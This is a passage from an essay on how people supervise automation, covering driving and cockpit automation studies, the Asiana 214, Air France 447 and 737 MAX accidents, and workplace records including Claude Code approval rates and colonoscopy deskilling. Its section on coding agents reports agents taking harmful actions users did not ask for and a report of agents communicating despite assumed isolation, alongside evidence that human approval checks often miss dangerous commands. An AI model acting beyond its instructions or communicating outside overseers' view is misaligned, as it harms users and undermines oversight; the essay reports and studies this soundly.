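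*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants, about half from simulators and half from roads or test tracks. All the studies compared Level 2 automation with manual driving. The paper reports the differences on a scale where 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

Overall, mental workload did not differ between manual and automated driving, which goes against the common idea that supervising a car is easier than driving it. When drivers also had a second task, they rated manual driving as more demanding. But their reactions in workload tests suggested that automation was slightly more demanding. Slow reactions are hard to interpret, however, because a driver may be slow from having too much to do or too little.

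Drivers looked away from the road more with automation, both in simulators and on real roads, a medium-sized difference of 0.51. They also did more unrelated things, such as using a phone, but the difference was 0.76 in simulators and only 0.11 on roads, where it was not statistically significant. The simulator figure came from only three groups of participants, but the gap is a reason not to assume that people would neglect a real car as much as a simulated one.

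Most of the road studies also differed somewhat from ordinary driving. In all but one, an experimenter sat in the car, and only that one included a period in which drivers could choose when to use the automation. During this period, their workload was the same with and without it. Vasta and Biondi also excluded studies that looked only at taking over from automation, so their results cover how drivers supervise a working system, not how well they respond when it fails.

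### Which flying skills fade

A driver who takes over after half an hour has had little time to lose skills, but airline pilots may rely on automation for years. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reported how this affected 16 pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots flew some tasks with automation, some by hand, and some by hand using only raw instrument data. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the researchers recorded how often the pilots strayed significantly from the correct speed, altitude or course.

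The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the aircraft well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display (Werfelman, 2015, *Use It or Lose It*). Prophet found a similar division in 1976 among pilots returning after a break. They largely kept well-learned physical skills, but within months they had become noticeably worse at remembering procedures, making calculations and knowing where they were.

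These results support only part of Bainbridge's argument that physical skills and knowledge both fade without use. The pilots' physical skills lasted better than she predicted, perhaps because they had learned them so thoroughly. Their difficulty in keeping track of the flight mentally is closer to what she expected. However, a single test doesn't show how skilled the 16 pilots had been before, so it can't establish how much skill they had lost or whether automation was responsible.

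The difference between these skills could affect how much control pilots think they would have in an emergency. A pilot whose occasional manual landings go smoothly may conclude that she is ready to take over, even though those landings are a poor test of whether she could work out her position if the map display failed.

### Confidence in taking over

Neither meta-analysis measured how much control people felt they had. The closest evidence comes from the nuclear operators, who reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased, even though their measured performance did not get worse. This suggests that experienced operators can notice when automation leaves them less involved. It does not support the idea that they still feel in control, although out-of-the-loop problems are not quite the same as a lack of control.

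The Volvo drivers' trust ratings don't show whether some of them had also relaxed because they were confident they could step in at the last moment.

Researchers could test whether people realize they are losing influence by adding one question to the standard experiment. Just before the automation fails, they could ask participants how likely they would be to notice a failure in time and correct it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of students recover from a failure of the simplest space-capsule aid, 60% from a failure of the next and 40% from a failure of the most automated. If the students' average estimate stays at 80% for all three aids instead of also falling to 60% and 40%, they have not noticed that they are losing influence. Because the question might make participants more alert, the researchers should ask only a randomly chosen half and check whether that half recovers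 more often.

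## What three aircraft accident investigations found

An airliner's recorders store the crew's words, the movements of the controls and the state of the automation, so after a crash investigators can compare what the pilots thought a system was doing with what it did. Unlike simulator studies, these cases involve real danger. Investigators don't ask pilots to rate how much control they felt they had, but pilots' remarks in the cockpit and in later interviews give some idea.

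Three especially well-documented cases are the crashes of a Boeing 777 at San Francisco in 2013, an Airbus A330 in the Atlantic in 2009, and two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019. Each crew had trouble understanding the automation, but for different reasons. Only the San Francisco pilots seem to have been under an illusion of control.

### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214 from Seoul hit a seawall just short of the runway in good weather. Three of the 291 passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board's summary, *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, describes how the aircraft came in too high, then lost speed and sank below the proper path with its engines idling.

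The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was new to the 777, and an instructor sat beside him. The radio beam that normally guides aircraft down to that runway was out of service, so he had to judge the descent by eye. *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015) reports that he had never done this in a real 777 and felt stressed about it.

The accident turned on the *autothrottle*, which moves the engines' thrust levers automatically. In speed mode, it adds or removes thrust to keep the speed the pilots have selected. In hold mode, it leaves the levers where they are. Albright, in *Case Study*, reproduces long passages of the NTSB's report, which show how the autothrottle went from one mode to the other:

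1. The pilot set 3,000 feet on the autopilot panel, the height to climb to if he had to abandon the landing.
2. Less than a minute later, wanting to come down faster, he selected "flight level change", a mode that takes the aircraft to the selected height. The aircraft was at about 1,550 feet, so it started to climb.
3. About three seconds later he disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. Overriding the levers by hand put the autothrottle into hold mode.
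4. Five seconds after that, the selected speed changed to 137 knots, the right speed for landing. In hold mode, this setting had no effect on the engines.

The pilot told investigators he had believed that the autothrottle would always keep the selected speed as long as it was on, and would take over again after he let go of the levers. He also thought it would add thrust automatically if the aircraft became dangerously slow, as a similar system did on the Airbus he had flown before. The 777 did have such a feature, but it did not work in hold mode. FlightGlobal reports he was "astonished" that the autothrottle had not kept the speed up.

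So for the last 72 seconds, the selected speed was a placebo control. The pilots had chosen 137 knots and expected the engines to respond, but the engines would have done the same whatever number they had chosen. For a while they could not have discovered this by watching the speed:

| Time before impact | Height | Airspeed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 seconds | About 1,550 ft | 172 knots | Flight level change starts a climb |
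| 72 seconds | About 1,300 ft | 165 knots | The selected speed changes to 137 knots |
| 35 seconds | 500 ft | 137 knots | The aircraft reaches the selected speed and keeps slowing |
| 19 seconds | 219 ft | 122 knots | Four red lights by the runway show that it is far too low |
| 11 seconds | 124 ft | 114 knots | An alert sounds |
| 7 seconds | 90 ft | 110 knots | The instructor pushes the thrust levers forward |
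| 0 seconds | | 106 knots | The aircraft hits the seawall |

Until the speed fell to 137 knots, a working autothrottle would also have kept the engines at idle, because the aircraft was too fast. For about 40 seconds, the pilots therefore saw the same readings they would have seen if the autothrottle had been controlling the speed, as they believed. After that, they had 24 seconds to notice the problem before it was too late to climb away. The instructor took about 17 seconds to notice the low speed and the pilot flying took at least 24, according to William Bramble, an NTSB investigator whose account Rosenkrans reports. Bramble thinks they looked at the speed less because they believed the autothrottle was controlling it.

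The pilots could still have changed the result by pushing the levers forward at any time. They could also have switched off both *flight directors*, which display steering guidance to each pilot. Even a fraction of a second with both off would have returned the autothrottle to speed mode and restored automatic speed control. Asiana's pilots had an informal habit of switching both off before a visual landing and then turning one back on. Both pilots on this flight remembered doing this, although not to restore speed control, but the NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a set of slides from the investigation, shows that the two switches were never off at the same moment.

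At 500 feet, the airline's rules required the pilots to abandon the landing because the aircraft was descending too fast with its engines at idle. They continued, as crews do in about 97% of unstable approaches across the industry. Tests showed that the aircraft would probably have missed the seawall if they had started to climb away 11 seconds before impact, but the instructor added thrust four seconds later. Roger Cox of the NTSB estimates in Business Insurance's *US investigators propose review of flight controls after Asiana crash* that low-speed protection in hold mode would have added thrust about 20 seconds before impact, which might have prevented the accident.

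### How many other pilots misunderstood it

The accident reveals more about automation than one pilot's misunderstanding would, because some of the people who trained him were also unsure how the autothrottle worked. When investigators asked instructor captains about the same sequence of actions, one wrongly predicted that the autothrottle would stay in speed mode, another didn't know what it would do, and two answered correctly. A simulator instructor who had taught Asiana's pilots since 2006 had learned only in 2012 that hold mode offered no low-speed protection. The ground instructor who taught the accident pilot had seen the autothrottle fail to keep the speed three times and still did not understand why, FlightGlobal reports. But he had warned his students about it, including this pilot.

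Accounts conflict about how well pilots at other airlines knew of the problem. AirlineReporter's *Takeaways from the NTSB Asiana 214 Report* (2014) describes it as well known among 777 pilots, who called it the "FLCH trap" after the abbreviation for flight level change. The head of training at another large 777 operator told the NTSB that he didn't think it was widely known at all. A test pilot for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had also not understood the feature on the similar Boeing 787. Both accounts could be true if pilots who had encountered the problem had a name for it and the rest had never heard of it, but nobody seems to have tested a representative sample.

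Asiana said its pilots had reasonably believed that the autothrottle would keep the aircraft fast enough, and KQED reports that American and European regulators had warned Boeing about the autothrottle's behaviour. Boeing replied that the crew had "numerous cues" to the low speed, according to AIN's *Asiana Critical of Boeing 777's Autothrottle Design* (2014). Both arguments are sound up to a point. Both pilots had the speed displayed in front of them, along with the word "HOLD", which had a green box around it for the first ten seconds. But a person who is sure that a machine is controlling the speed has less reason to look at either. Albright doubts that excessive reliance on automation explains the accident and puts more weight on the pilots' poor grasp of visual approaches and of how their automation worked.

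The pilot's illusion was also narrow. He told investigators that he was not confident in his understanding of the automatic flight system and needed to study it more. During the approach he worried that he would fail his training flight. He does not seem to have felt in complete control. But he assumed that the engines would follow his speed setting, and in that respect he had less control than he felt he had. This belief can also count as misplaced trust in the autothrottle. An illusion of control and misplaced trust are hard to separate when a person controls something only by giving instructions to a machine.

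### Mode awareness

The psychologists Nadine Sarter and David Woods described this kind of error long before the accident. *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995) defines *mode awareness* as a supervisor's ability to track and anticipate the behaviour of automated systems. A simple device changes mode only when its user changes it, so the typical error is to do something that would be right in another mode, such as pressing the accelerator with the car in reverse. More advanced automation can also change mode by itself, for example when it reaches a target height or as a side effect of another action. The operator then has to keep track of changes she did not ask for, and can go wrong by doing nothing when the machine stops behaving as she expects.

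The Asiana pilot made two errors within ten seconds. He first selected the wrong mode for his purpose, which he noticed almost at once because the aircraft started to climb. His correction then changed the autothrottle's mode, which he did not notice because the change had no immediate visible effect. This suggests that automation may be less dangerous when it does something visibly wrong than when it fails to act, because the operator has to detect a failure to act from a reading that gradually goes wrong.

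In a study published in 1994, Sarter and Woods also tested 20 airline pilots in a simulator. Most of the pilots' difficulties came from losing track of the automation's mode or from gaps in their knowledge of how it worked, and some pilots were unaware of those gaps. In 2007, Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens recorded the eye movements of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots during a simulated flight. The pilots watched speed, height and direction much more than the labels showing the automation's modes. They often failed to check a mode they had just selected or to notice an automatic change. Some looked at a label without working out what it meant for the aircraft, much as some participants in the space-capsule experiments looked at a reading without taking it in.

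This research gives one reason why people could understand automation less as it becomes more capable. Each added function brings more modes and more ways of moving between them, and pilots encounter some of these too rarely to learn them from experience. Rosenkrans reports that 60% of pilots in a 2012 study did not feel comfortable with their understanding of the automatic flight system until they had flown with it for about three months. The pilots estimated that about 42% of their knowledge of the system came from learning on the job. But the number of modes depends on design as well as capability. If the 777's low-speed protection had also worked in hold mode, the aircraft would have been more capable and easier to understand.

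Other crews have been wrong about which mode their automation was in. In 1972, the crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet over Florida were busy with a faulty landing-gear light when the autopilot stopped holding altitude, probably because one of them had nudged the control column. Nobody noticed the slow descent until just before the crash. In 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 crashed near Amsterdam after a faulty height reading led the autothrottle to cut thrust as if the aircraft were about to touch down, while the autopilot continued to fly the approach. Dekker (2023), in *Human Factors Report*, writes that the automation surprised the crew and that they noticed the loss of speed too late to recover. He blames training that did not adequately teach pilots how the automation worked or how subtle failures would affect it.

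Valerie Gawron collected 26 such accidents and incidents in a 2019 review for MITRE, an American research organisation. Endsley's count comes from this review. The cases show that pilots' confusion about automation recurs across decades, airlines and manufacturers.

### Air France 447

The crew of Air France 447 stopped understanding the situation in less than a minute and said so. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. The captain had gone to rest and left two copilots in charge, according to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012). Ice crystals then blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, and the speed readings began to disagree.

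As a result, the autopilot disconnected automatically, and the flight controls switched from *normal law* to *alternate law*. In normal law, computers limit the pilot's commands so that the aircraft cannot stall however hard the pilot pulls on the stick, a protection that alternate law lacks. A stall happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. The pilot recovers by lowering the nose.

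The *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, France's civil aviation safety investigator, traces the crash of Air France Flight 447 from the loss of speed readings to control inputs that destabilised the aircraft. The pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet while losing speed. The crew did not connect the missing speed readings with the procedure for that problem, which called for a set nose angle and thrust level. They were also slow to recognise how far the aircraft had departed from its path. The aircraft then stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. The aircraft hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

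The cockpit recording shows that the copilots knew early on that they had lost the speed readings, and one of them read out the message about alternate law. But later in the recording, the pilot flying said he thought they were going extremely fast, when they were falling with too little forward speed to fly. He pulled the stick back for most of the descent. At low altitude in normal law, pulling back with full thrust is a safe way to climb, because the computers prevent a stall. He may have fallen back on this habit after the protection had gone, but he died in the crash, so this can't be confirmed.

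The design of the stall warning made the stall harder to recognise. The computers treated readings from the airflow sensors as invalid when the measured speed was very low, so the warning stopped when the stall was at its worst. When the pilot briefly lowered the nose, the measured speed rose, the computers accepted the readings again and the warning came back. Lowering the nose was the right action, but it seemed to set off the warning. The other copilot also could not feel his colleague's stick movements, because the two sticks on an A330 do not move together.

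If the pilots had kept the wings level and left the nose and thrust roughly where they were, the flight would probably have continued to Paris, because the speed readings returned to normal in about a minute. Even after the stall began, they could have recovered by lowering the nose and keeping it down, though the longer they waited, the more height they would have needed.

About a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the copilot flying the aircraft said that he no longer had any control of it. This is nearly the opposite of an illusion of control. He felt powerless, but his stick inputs still had a large effect, and they made the aircraft less likely to survive than if he had done nothing. He needed different help from someone who wrongly feels in control. Telling him to be less confident would have been useless, because he needed to know what his stick was doing to the aircraft.

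The crash fits Bainbridge's warning that operators take over at the worst moment. The autopilot disconnected at night, and two pilots who had been monitoring a calm flight had to fly the aircraft without a reliable speed reading. The crash also fits the simulator tests, in which airline pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires than with handling the aircraft.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

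The pilots of the first 737 MAX to crash could not have had a correct picture of its automation, because Boeing had left one function, the *Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System* (MCAS), out of their manual and training. Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's engines, which were larger than those of earlier 737s and mounted further forward, tended to push the nose up in some conditions. If a sensor showed that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. It operated only in manual flight with the wing flaps retracted.

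MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single fault could trigger it. Each activation could last nearly ten seconds. A pilot could stop it with the electric trim switches on the control column, which also move the tail. If the sensor reading was still high, MCAS started again five seconds after the pilot released the switches.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. According to the final report by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019), the pilots had conflicting speed and height readings and a stall warning that shook the captain's control column. Once the flaps were up, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times while the first officer searched for a checklist that would explain the faulty readings. After the captain handed over the controls, the first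 officer made shorter corrections, and MCAS put the aircraft into a dive and it crashed into the sea. All 189 people aboard died.

The pilots could have stopped MCAS by switching off the electric trim, then adjusted the tail by turning a wheel by hand. The crew on the aircraft's previous flight had done this the evening before, without knowing that MCAS existed, and had landed safely. They did not record in the maintenance log that they had switched off the electric trim, so the next crew had no description of the remedy.

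Boeing said nothing about MCAS partly because it assumed that pilots would treat any unwanted movement of the tail as a familiar emergency, whatever the cause, and respond within seconds. It also had a commercial reason, according to a 2020 report by the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives. Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, and had promised one airline a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed that training. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements about MCAS. One of the two was the only person prosecutors charged, and a jury later acquitted him.

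By the second crash, crews had more information. Eight days after the Lion Air accident, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin that described the symptoms and told pilots to follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer. The bulletin did not mention MCAS, which Boeing named in a message to airlines a few days later.

On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed soon after take-off, and MCAS pushed the nose down. Investigators reported that the first officer suggested switching off the electric trim and that the captain agreed. This was the remedy, but MCAS had already moved the tail a long way, and the aircraft was flying very fast because thrust was still at its take-off setting. At that speed, the force of the air on the tail made the trim wheel extremely hard to turn by hand. The recorded data suggest that the pilots then switched the electric trim back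 on. MCAS started again, and the aircraft dived into the ground about six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people aboard.

The Ethiopian crew could have reduced thrust and used the electric trim more before switching it off, an option Boeing's bulletin mentioned. American and French investigators complained that Ethiopia's final report paid too little attention to these actions. But the accident shows that better understanding does not always restore influence. The Ethiopian crew understood more than the Lion Air crew about how to stop the tail from moving, but they could not save their aircraft either.

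### Separating the three failures

These accidents often appear together as examples of people losing control to automation. Sorted by the three parts of the claim, they look quite different:

| Accident | Felt control | Understanding | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asiana 214 | The pilot expected the engines to follow his speed setting | Wrong about the autothrottle's mode | None through the setting, but ample through the thrust levers |
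| Air France 447 | The pilot said he had no control | Lost under stress, with missing and misleading information | Large, but in the wrong direction |
| Lion Air 610 | No direct evidence | Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS | Enough to save the aircraft, as the previous crew had shown |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302 | No direct evidence | Partial, after Boeing's bulletin | Fell quickly as the aircraft gained speed |

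Only the Asiana pilot clearly overestimated what one of his own actions would do. The Lion Air pilots presumably believed before take-off that nothing would move the tail against their commands in manual flight. One could call this a more general illusion of control, but almost anyone using a machine with a hidden defect has a similar belief, and the pilots had no means of discovering the defect. Once MCAS activated, they must have known that something was opposing them.

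The distinction affects what would have helped. For Asiana, the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014) asked the airline to tell pilots to switch off both flight directors in this situation when not following them, and to let pilots fly by hand more often. The Air France copilots needed practice handling missing speed readings at high altitude. The Lion Air crew needed Boeing to tell them about MCAS, and both MAX crews needed a design in which one faulty sensor could not repeatedly activate MCAS. Only the Asiana remedy mainly concerns pilots' beliefs about the effects of their own settings.

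### The moral crumple zone

After an accident, people who had limited control over an automated system may still take most of the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a *moral crumple zone* in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the companies behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and Air France 447.

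The idea is useful here because people can be held responsible for outcomes they had little influence over. A company that keeps a person nominally in charge of an automated system may find it convenient to blame her when something goes wrong. In the earlier example, an investigator who looked only at one of the faults that System B's reviewer missed would see that she had approved it, and might not ask whether anyone in her position could have caught it.

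The BEA states at the start of its report that its investigations are not intended to apportion blame or liability. Still, the order in which investigators list causes can influence who gets the blame. All four parts of the NTSB's probable cause for Asiana 214 are things the crew did or failed to do. The NTSB lists the autothrottle's complexity, and its inadequate description in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training, afterward as contributing factors. Robert Sumwalt, a member of the board, said at the hearing that he did not think the case was about the crew's competence. He thought the pilot had expected the aircraft to do something it was not designed to do.

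Legal blame for the Air France 447 crash has now moved from the pilots to Air France and Airbus. A Paris court acquitted both companies of involuntary manslaughter in 2023, finding that they had been careless but that their carelessness had no certain causal link to the crash. ETV Bharat's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reports that the Paris Court of Appeal reversed that decision on 21 May 2026. It convicted both companies, called them "solely and entirely responsible", and fined each the maximum of €225,000. The presiding judge said of the pilots that "nothing can be held against them".

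Boursorama's *Crash du Rio-Paris* reports that the court faulted Airbus for underestimating how serious the probe failures were and for not properly informing the airlines, although it knew of 20 cases of icing at high altitude. The court faulted Air France for not training its pilots for the combination of failures they met, and for paying too little attention to reports from crews who had experienced similar ones. The judges concluded that the pilots did not understand what looked like a general breakdown of the aircraft's systems, because nobody had told them enough about icing and its effects.

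The ruling is not final. Both companies deny criminal fault and said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases. At the appeal trial, Airbus's representative argued that human factors had been decisive, according to Imaz Press' *Condamnées en appel pour le crash Rio-Paris*. The court's reasoning is also more cautious than the phrase "solely and entirely responsible" suggests. It relied on the principle that a fault that contributes to a death can justify a conviction even if it was not the only cause, and it did not rule out pilot error.

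Elish's idea fits some of this history. For years the companies blamed the pilots, who had died and could not defend themselves. But the copilots did control the aircraft, in the sense of influencing it, because their inputs caused the stall. They lacked the training and information to use that influence well. The Lion Air crew had even less chance, since they did not know what was counteracting their inputs. Anyone who calls an operator a moral crumple zone should therefore say whether the operator lacked influence over the result or lacked the understanding to use it. Blaming the operator may be unfair in either case, but working controls would solve only the lack of influence.

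### The limits of accident evidence

Accident investigators mostly see failures. The pilots of the previous Lion Air flight dealt with the same fault and landed, but few people would have heard of that flight if the next crew had found the right switches. The 20 icing cases known to Airbus also ended without a crash. If those were the only cases besides Air France 447, crews coped in 20 out of 21, or about 95%. The true share is probably higher, because some crews may not have reported such an event. Despite its autothrottle, the 777 had flown for 18 years without a fatal accident before Asiana 214.

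Hindsight also makes the missed signs look clearer than they were. A reader who knows how the Asiana flight ended will notice the word "HOLD" on the display immediately. The pilots had to pick it out among many other labels and numbers while they were setting the flaps, watching the runway and getting clearance to land. It was about 3:30 in the morning by their body clocks. Most crews in the same position at 500 feet continue and land safely, but the Asiana pilots' decision to continue looks reckless now that the outcome is known.

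Interviews can also be unreliable evidence of what a pilot believed. The Asiana pilot explained his beliefs after the crash, when he had good reason to say that he had expected the autothrottle to keep the speed. Some evidence supports him. He left the engines at idle while the speed fell, as he would have done if he trusted the autothrottle, and other pilots at his airline had the same false belief. But a pilot who was too busy to look at the speed might also have left the engines at idle. For Air France 447, Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian Airlines 302, investigators had only recordings, because no one survived.

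The most important limit of these investigations is that they cannot establish that people lose understanding and influence as systems grow more capable. Investigators cannot rerun a flight with simpler automation and the same crew, and they have no count of the confusions that simpler aircraft caused. While airlines were adopting most of their automation, fatal accidents per flight fell to a small fraction of their level in the early 1970s. Automation probably deserves some of the credit, along with more reliable engines, ground-proximity warnings and better training. Pilots may understand their aircraft less well than their predecessors did and still crash much less often, which would be good for passengers and is what we would expect if the delegation objection is right. The falling rate is not evidence that pilots still understand their automation, because good automation would lower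 the rate whether or not they did.

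## Records of people supervising automation at work

Workplace records cover routine days as well as failures, while accident investigations cover only the few flights that went wrong. The records also span months of people's work in jobs with real consequences. Such records exist for programmers who use AI agents, doctors who use AI to look for growths in the bowel, and officials who can overrule a computer's risk score. Because they show what people did and sometimes whether it helped, they provide mostly evidence about people's influence, much less about their understanding, and almost none about how much control they felt they had.

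### Approving an AI agent's actions

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, sells a coding agent called Claude Code that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In its manual setting, the agent requests permission before each edit or command, and the user approves or rejects the request. The *approval rate* is the share of these requests that users approve. Users can also switch on automatic approval, which stops the requests, and they can interrupt the agent while it works. Anthropic counts interruptions per *turn*, the work the agent does in response to one message.

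Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93%. A later post, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), put it at 97%. For changes with experience, the main source is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, whose figures the website jc-aiwiki summarises:

| What Anthropic counted | Result |
|---|---|
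| Permission requests approved | 93%, later 97% |
| Proposed plans rejected | 39% |
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% among new users, over 40% among people with 750 or more sessions |
| Turns the user interrupted | 5% among people with about 10 sessions, about 9% among experienced users |

Anthropic has interpreted this behaviour both as a change in how users supervise and as a failure to check. In February, it wrote in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* that experienced users tend to stop reviewing each action and step in only when needed. In August, it wrote that a 97% approval rate suggests many users are clicking by reflex.

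The rise in interruptions supports the February interpretation, since people who had stopped paying attention would presumably interrupt less. But people who have switched on automatic approval can no longer reject requests, so interrupting is the main way left for them to object, and some of the extra interruptions may be replacing rejections.

The two rates are hard to compare because a turn can contain several requests. If a user rejects 3% of requests, each independently of the others, the chance of at least one rejection is 8.7% (1 − 0.97³) in a turn with three requests and 26% in a turn with ten. The first figure is about how often experienced users interrupt. Whether they object more or less often than people who review every step therefore depends on how many requests their turns would have produced. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest ones ran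 for more than 45 minutes.

The comparison between new and experienced users also mixes the effect of experience with differences in who keeps using the agent. Somebody with 750 sessions has learned how the agent behaves but also liked it enough to continue, while people it let down early may have left. Anthropic cautions, in the study as reposted by The Greek Courier (2026), that because the manual setting was the default, part of the shift may come from users adjusting the product to preferences they already had.

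A test with planted faults gives more direct evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

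This favours the view that people stop checking, at least for single commands. However, the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so people at work may check more carefully. The decline during a session may also be partly because the testers who clicked fastest would have reached 50 requests soonest. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it sells an agent that is more useful when it can run for hours without asking for approval. It published the test to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check as the default.

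People review plans more carefully than individual requests. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. The rate for plans is close to that in the spreadsheet study, where 10 of 24 people changed the agent's first plan. A plan states in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, at a point when changing it takes little effort. Users may reject a plan because it is faulty or because reading it gave them a better idea, but in both cases they change what happens next.

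Another Anthropic study, of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, found a similar division of work, in which people mostly decided what to build and the agent decided how. Both interpretations therefore seem partly right, since users have little influence over individual commands but a good deal over the aims and the plan. For many tasks that is sensible delegation, but a sound plan to tidy up a database can still include one command that deletes the wrong table. Someone who approves 97% of commands and believes this protects her from such accidents is probably mistaken.

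Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, and used an AI model to grade how serious any harm was. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was about as serious as deleting rows from a working company database. Because these sessions were already under suspicion, the figure does not give the rate in ordinary use, but it confirms that manual approval fails to stop some serious actions in real use.

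Few of these figures show what happens as the agent becomes more capable. The best clue comes from Anthropic's own staff. Over a few months in 2025, their interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A better agent, less careful staff, or both could explain the drop. Nobody reported what share of the remaining mistakes the staff caught or asked them how much control they felt.

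### Managing agents at Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic published a study of how AI had changed work inside the company. Two of its four authors are Anthropic economists, and it draws on internal data and 17 interviews with employees, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. Anthropic was again reporting on its own product, this time as used by people who help make it.

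In the study, the agents that employees directed were working about six times as many hours as the employees themselves by August 2026. An employee who did nothing but watch one agent at a time could therefore follow about a sixth of the work as it happened. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that *meta-work*, which means setting up, directing and supervising AI systems, rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. These figures are shares of AI sessions, not of employees' working time.

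Agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond. This figure doesn't show how thoroughly people reviewed the agents' work, because waiting time can include time when the person was away.

Infobae's *Anthropic redujo a la mitad la contratación de empleados jóvenes* (2026) reports that even non-technical staff would need more than half a working day each week to read everything their agents produce. Inc. Russia puts the figure much higher, at half their working time. The study both outlets describe estimates how long full reading would take, but does not establish how much people actually read.

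Comments from employees suggest that they feel differently from one another about their new role. TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* reports that engineers described becoming leaders and managers of agents, and in an April survey 20% of staff said their work had moved from doing tasks to "managing Claudes". Engineers described a similar shift in an earlier Anthropic staff study. Some now expect the strategic part of their job to grow from a fifth of it to nine tenths, which sounds like a gain in control. But two engineers sounded busy rather than powerful. One spoke of "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention", and the other compared the work to looking after several children at once. These remarks don't measure how much control employees feel, and an employee who calls herself a manager of agents may be describing her duties accurately.

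Engineers submitted about five times as many code changes as six months earlier, although the authors acknowledge that this does not necessarily mean better code. Anthropic says it has seen no sign of falling quality. If that is right, the company may control its results well even though its employees see only part of the work, much as a delivery firm can rely on drivers it does not watch. An information systems professor at Drexel University, quoted by Inc. Russia, warns that months of reliable work can make employees complacent, although the company will still hold them responsible for errors.

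It is unclear how far this applies outside software. Programming accounted for nearly half of agents' actions through Anthropic's public interface, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Programmers can also use tests to catch a bad change and restore an earlier version to undo it.

Supervisors also depend on their understanding of what the agents can do. An August 2026 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, discusses a July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the report, agents communicated with one another on a large scale, although their developer, OpenAI, had assumed they were isolated from one another.

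### Doctors working without their AI

People who supervise AI for long enough may also become worse at the work itself. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that extended use of AI degrades the mental abilities that overseers need. The best-known workplace evidence for such a decline comes from a different profession.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen, and in 20 randomised trials they raised the rate by about 8 percentage points on average.

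*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies from the three months before four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021 with colonoscopies done without it in the three months afterwards. The centres were in a trial that switched the AI on or off according to the date. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

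| Period | AI | Examinations | With at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards | Off that day | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards | On | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5). It fell at all four centres and for most doctors, though four improved. If the AI caused the drop, doctors lost about a fifth of their unaided detection rate within months.

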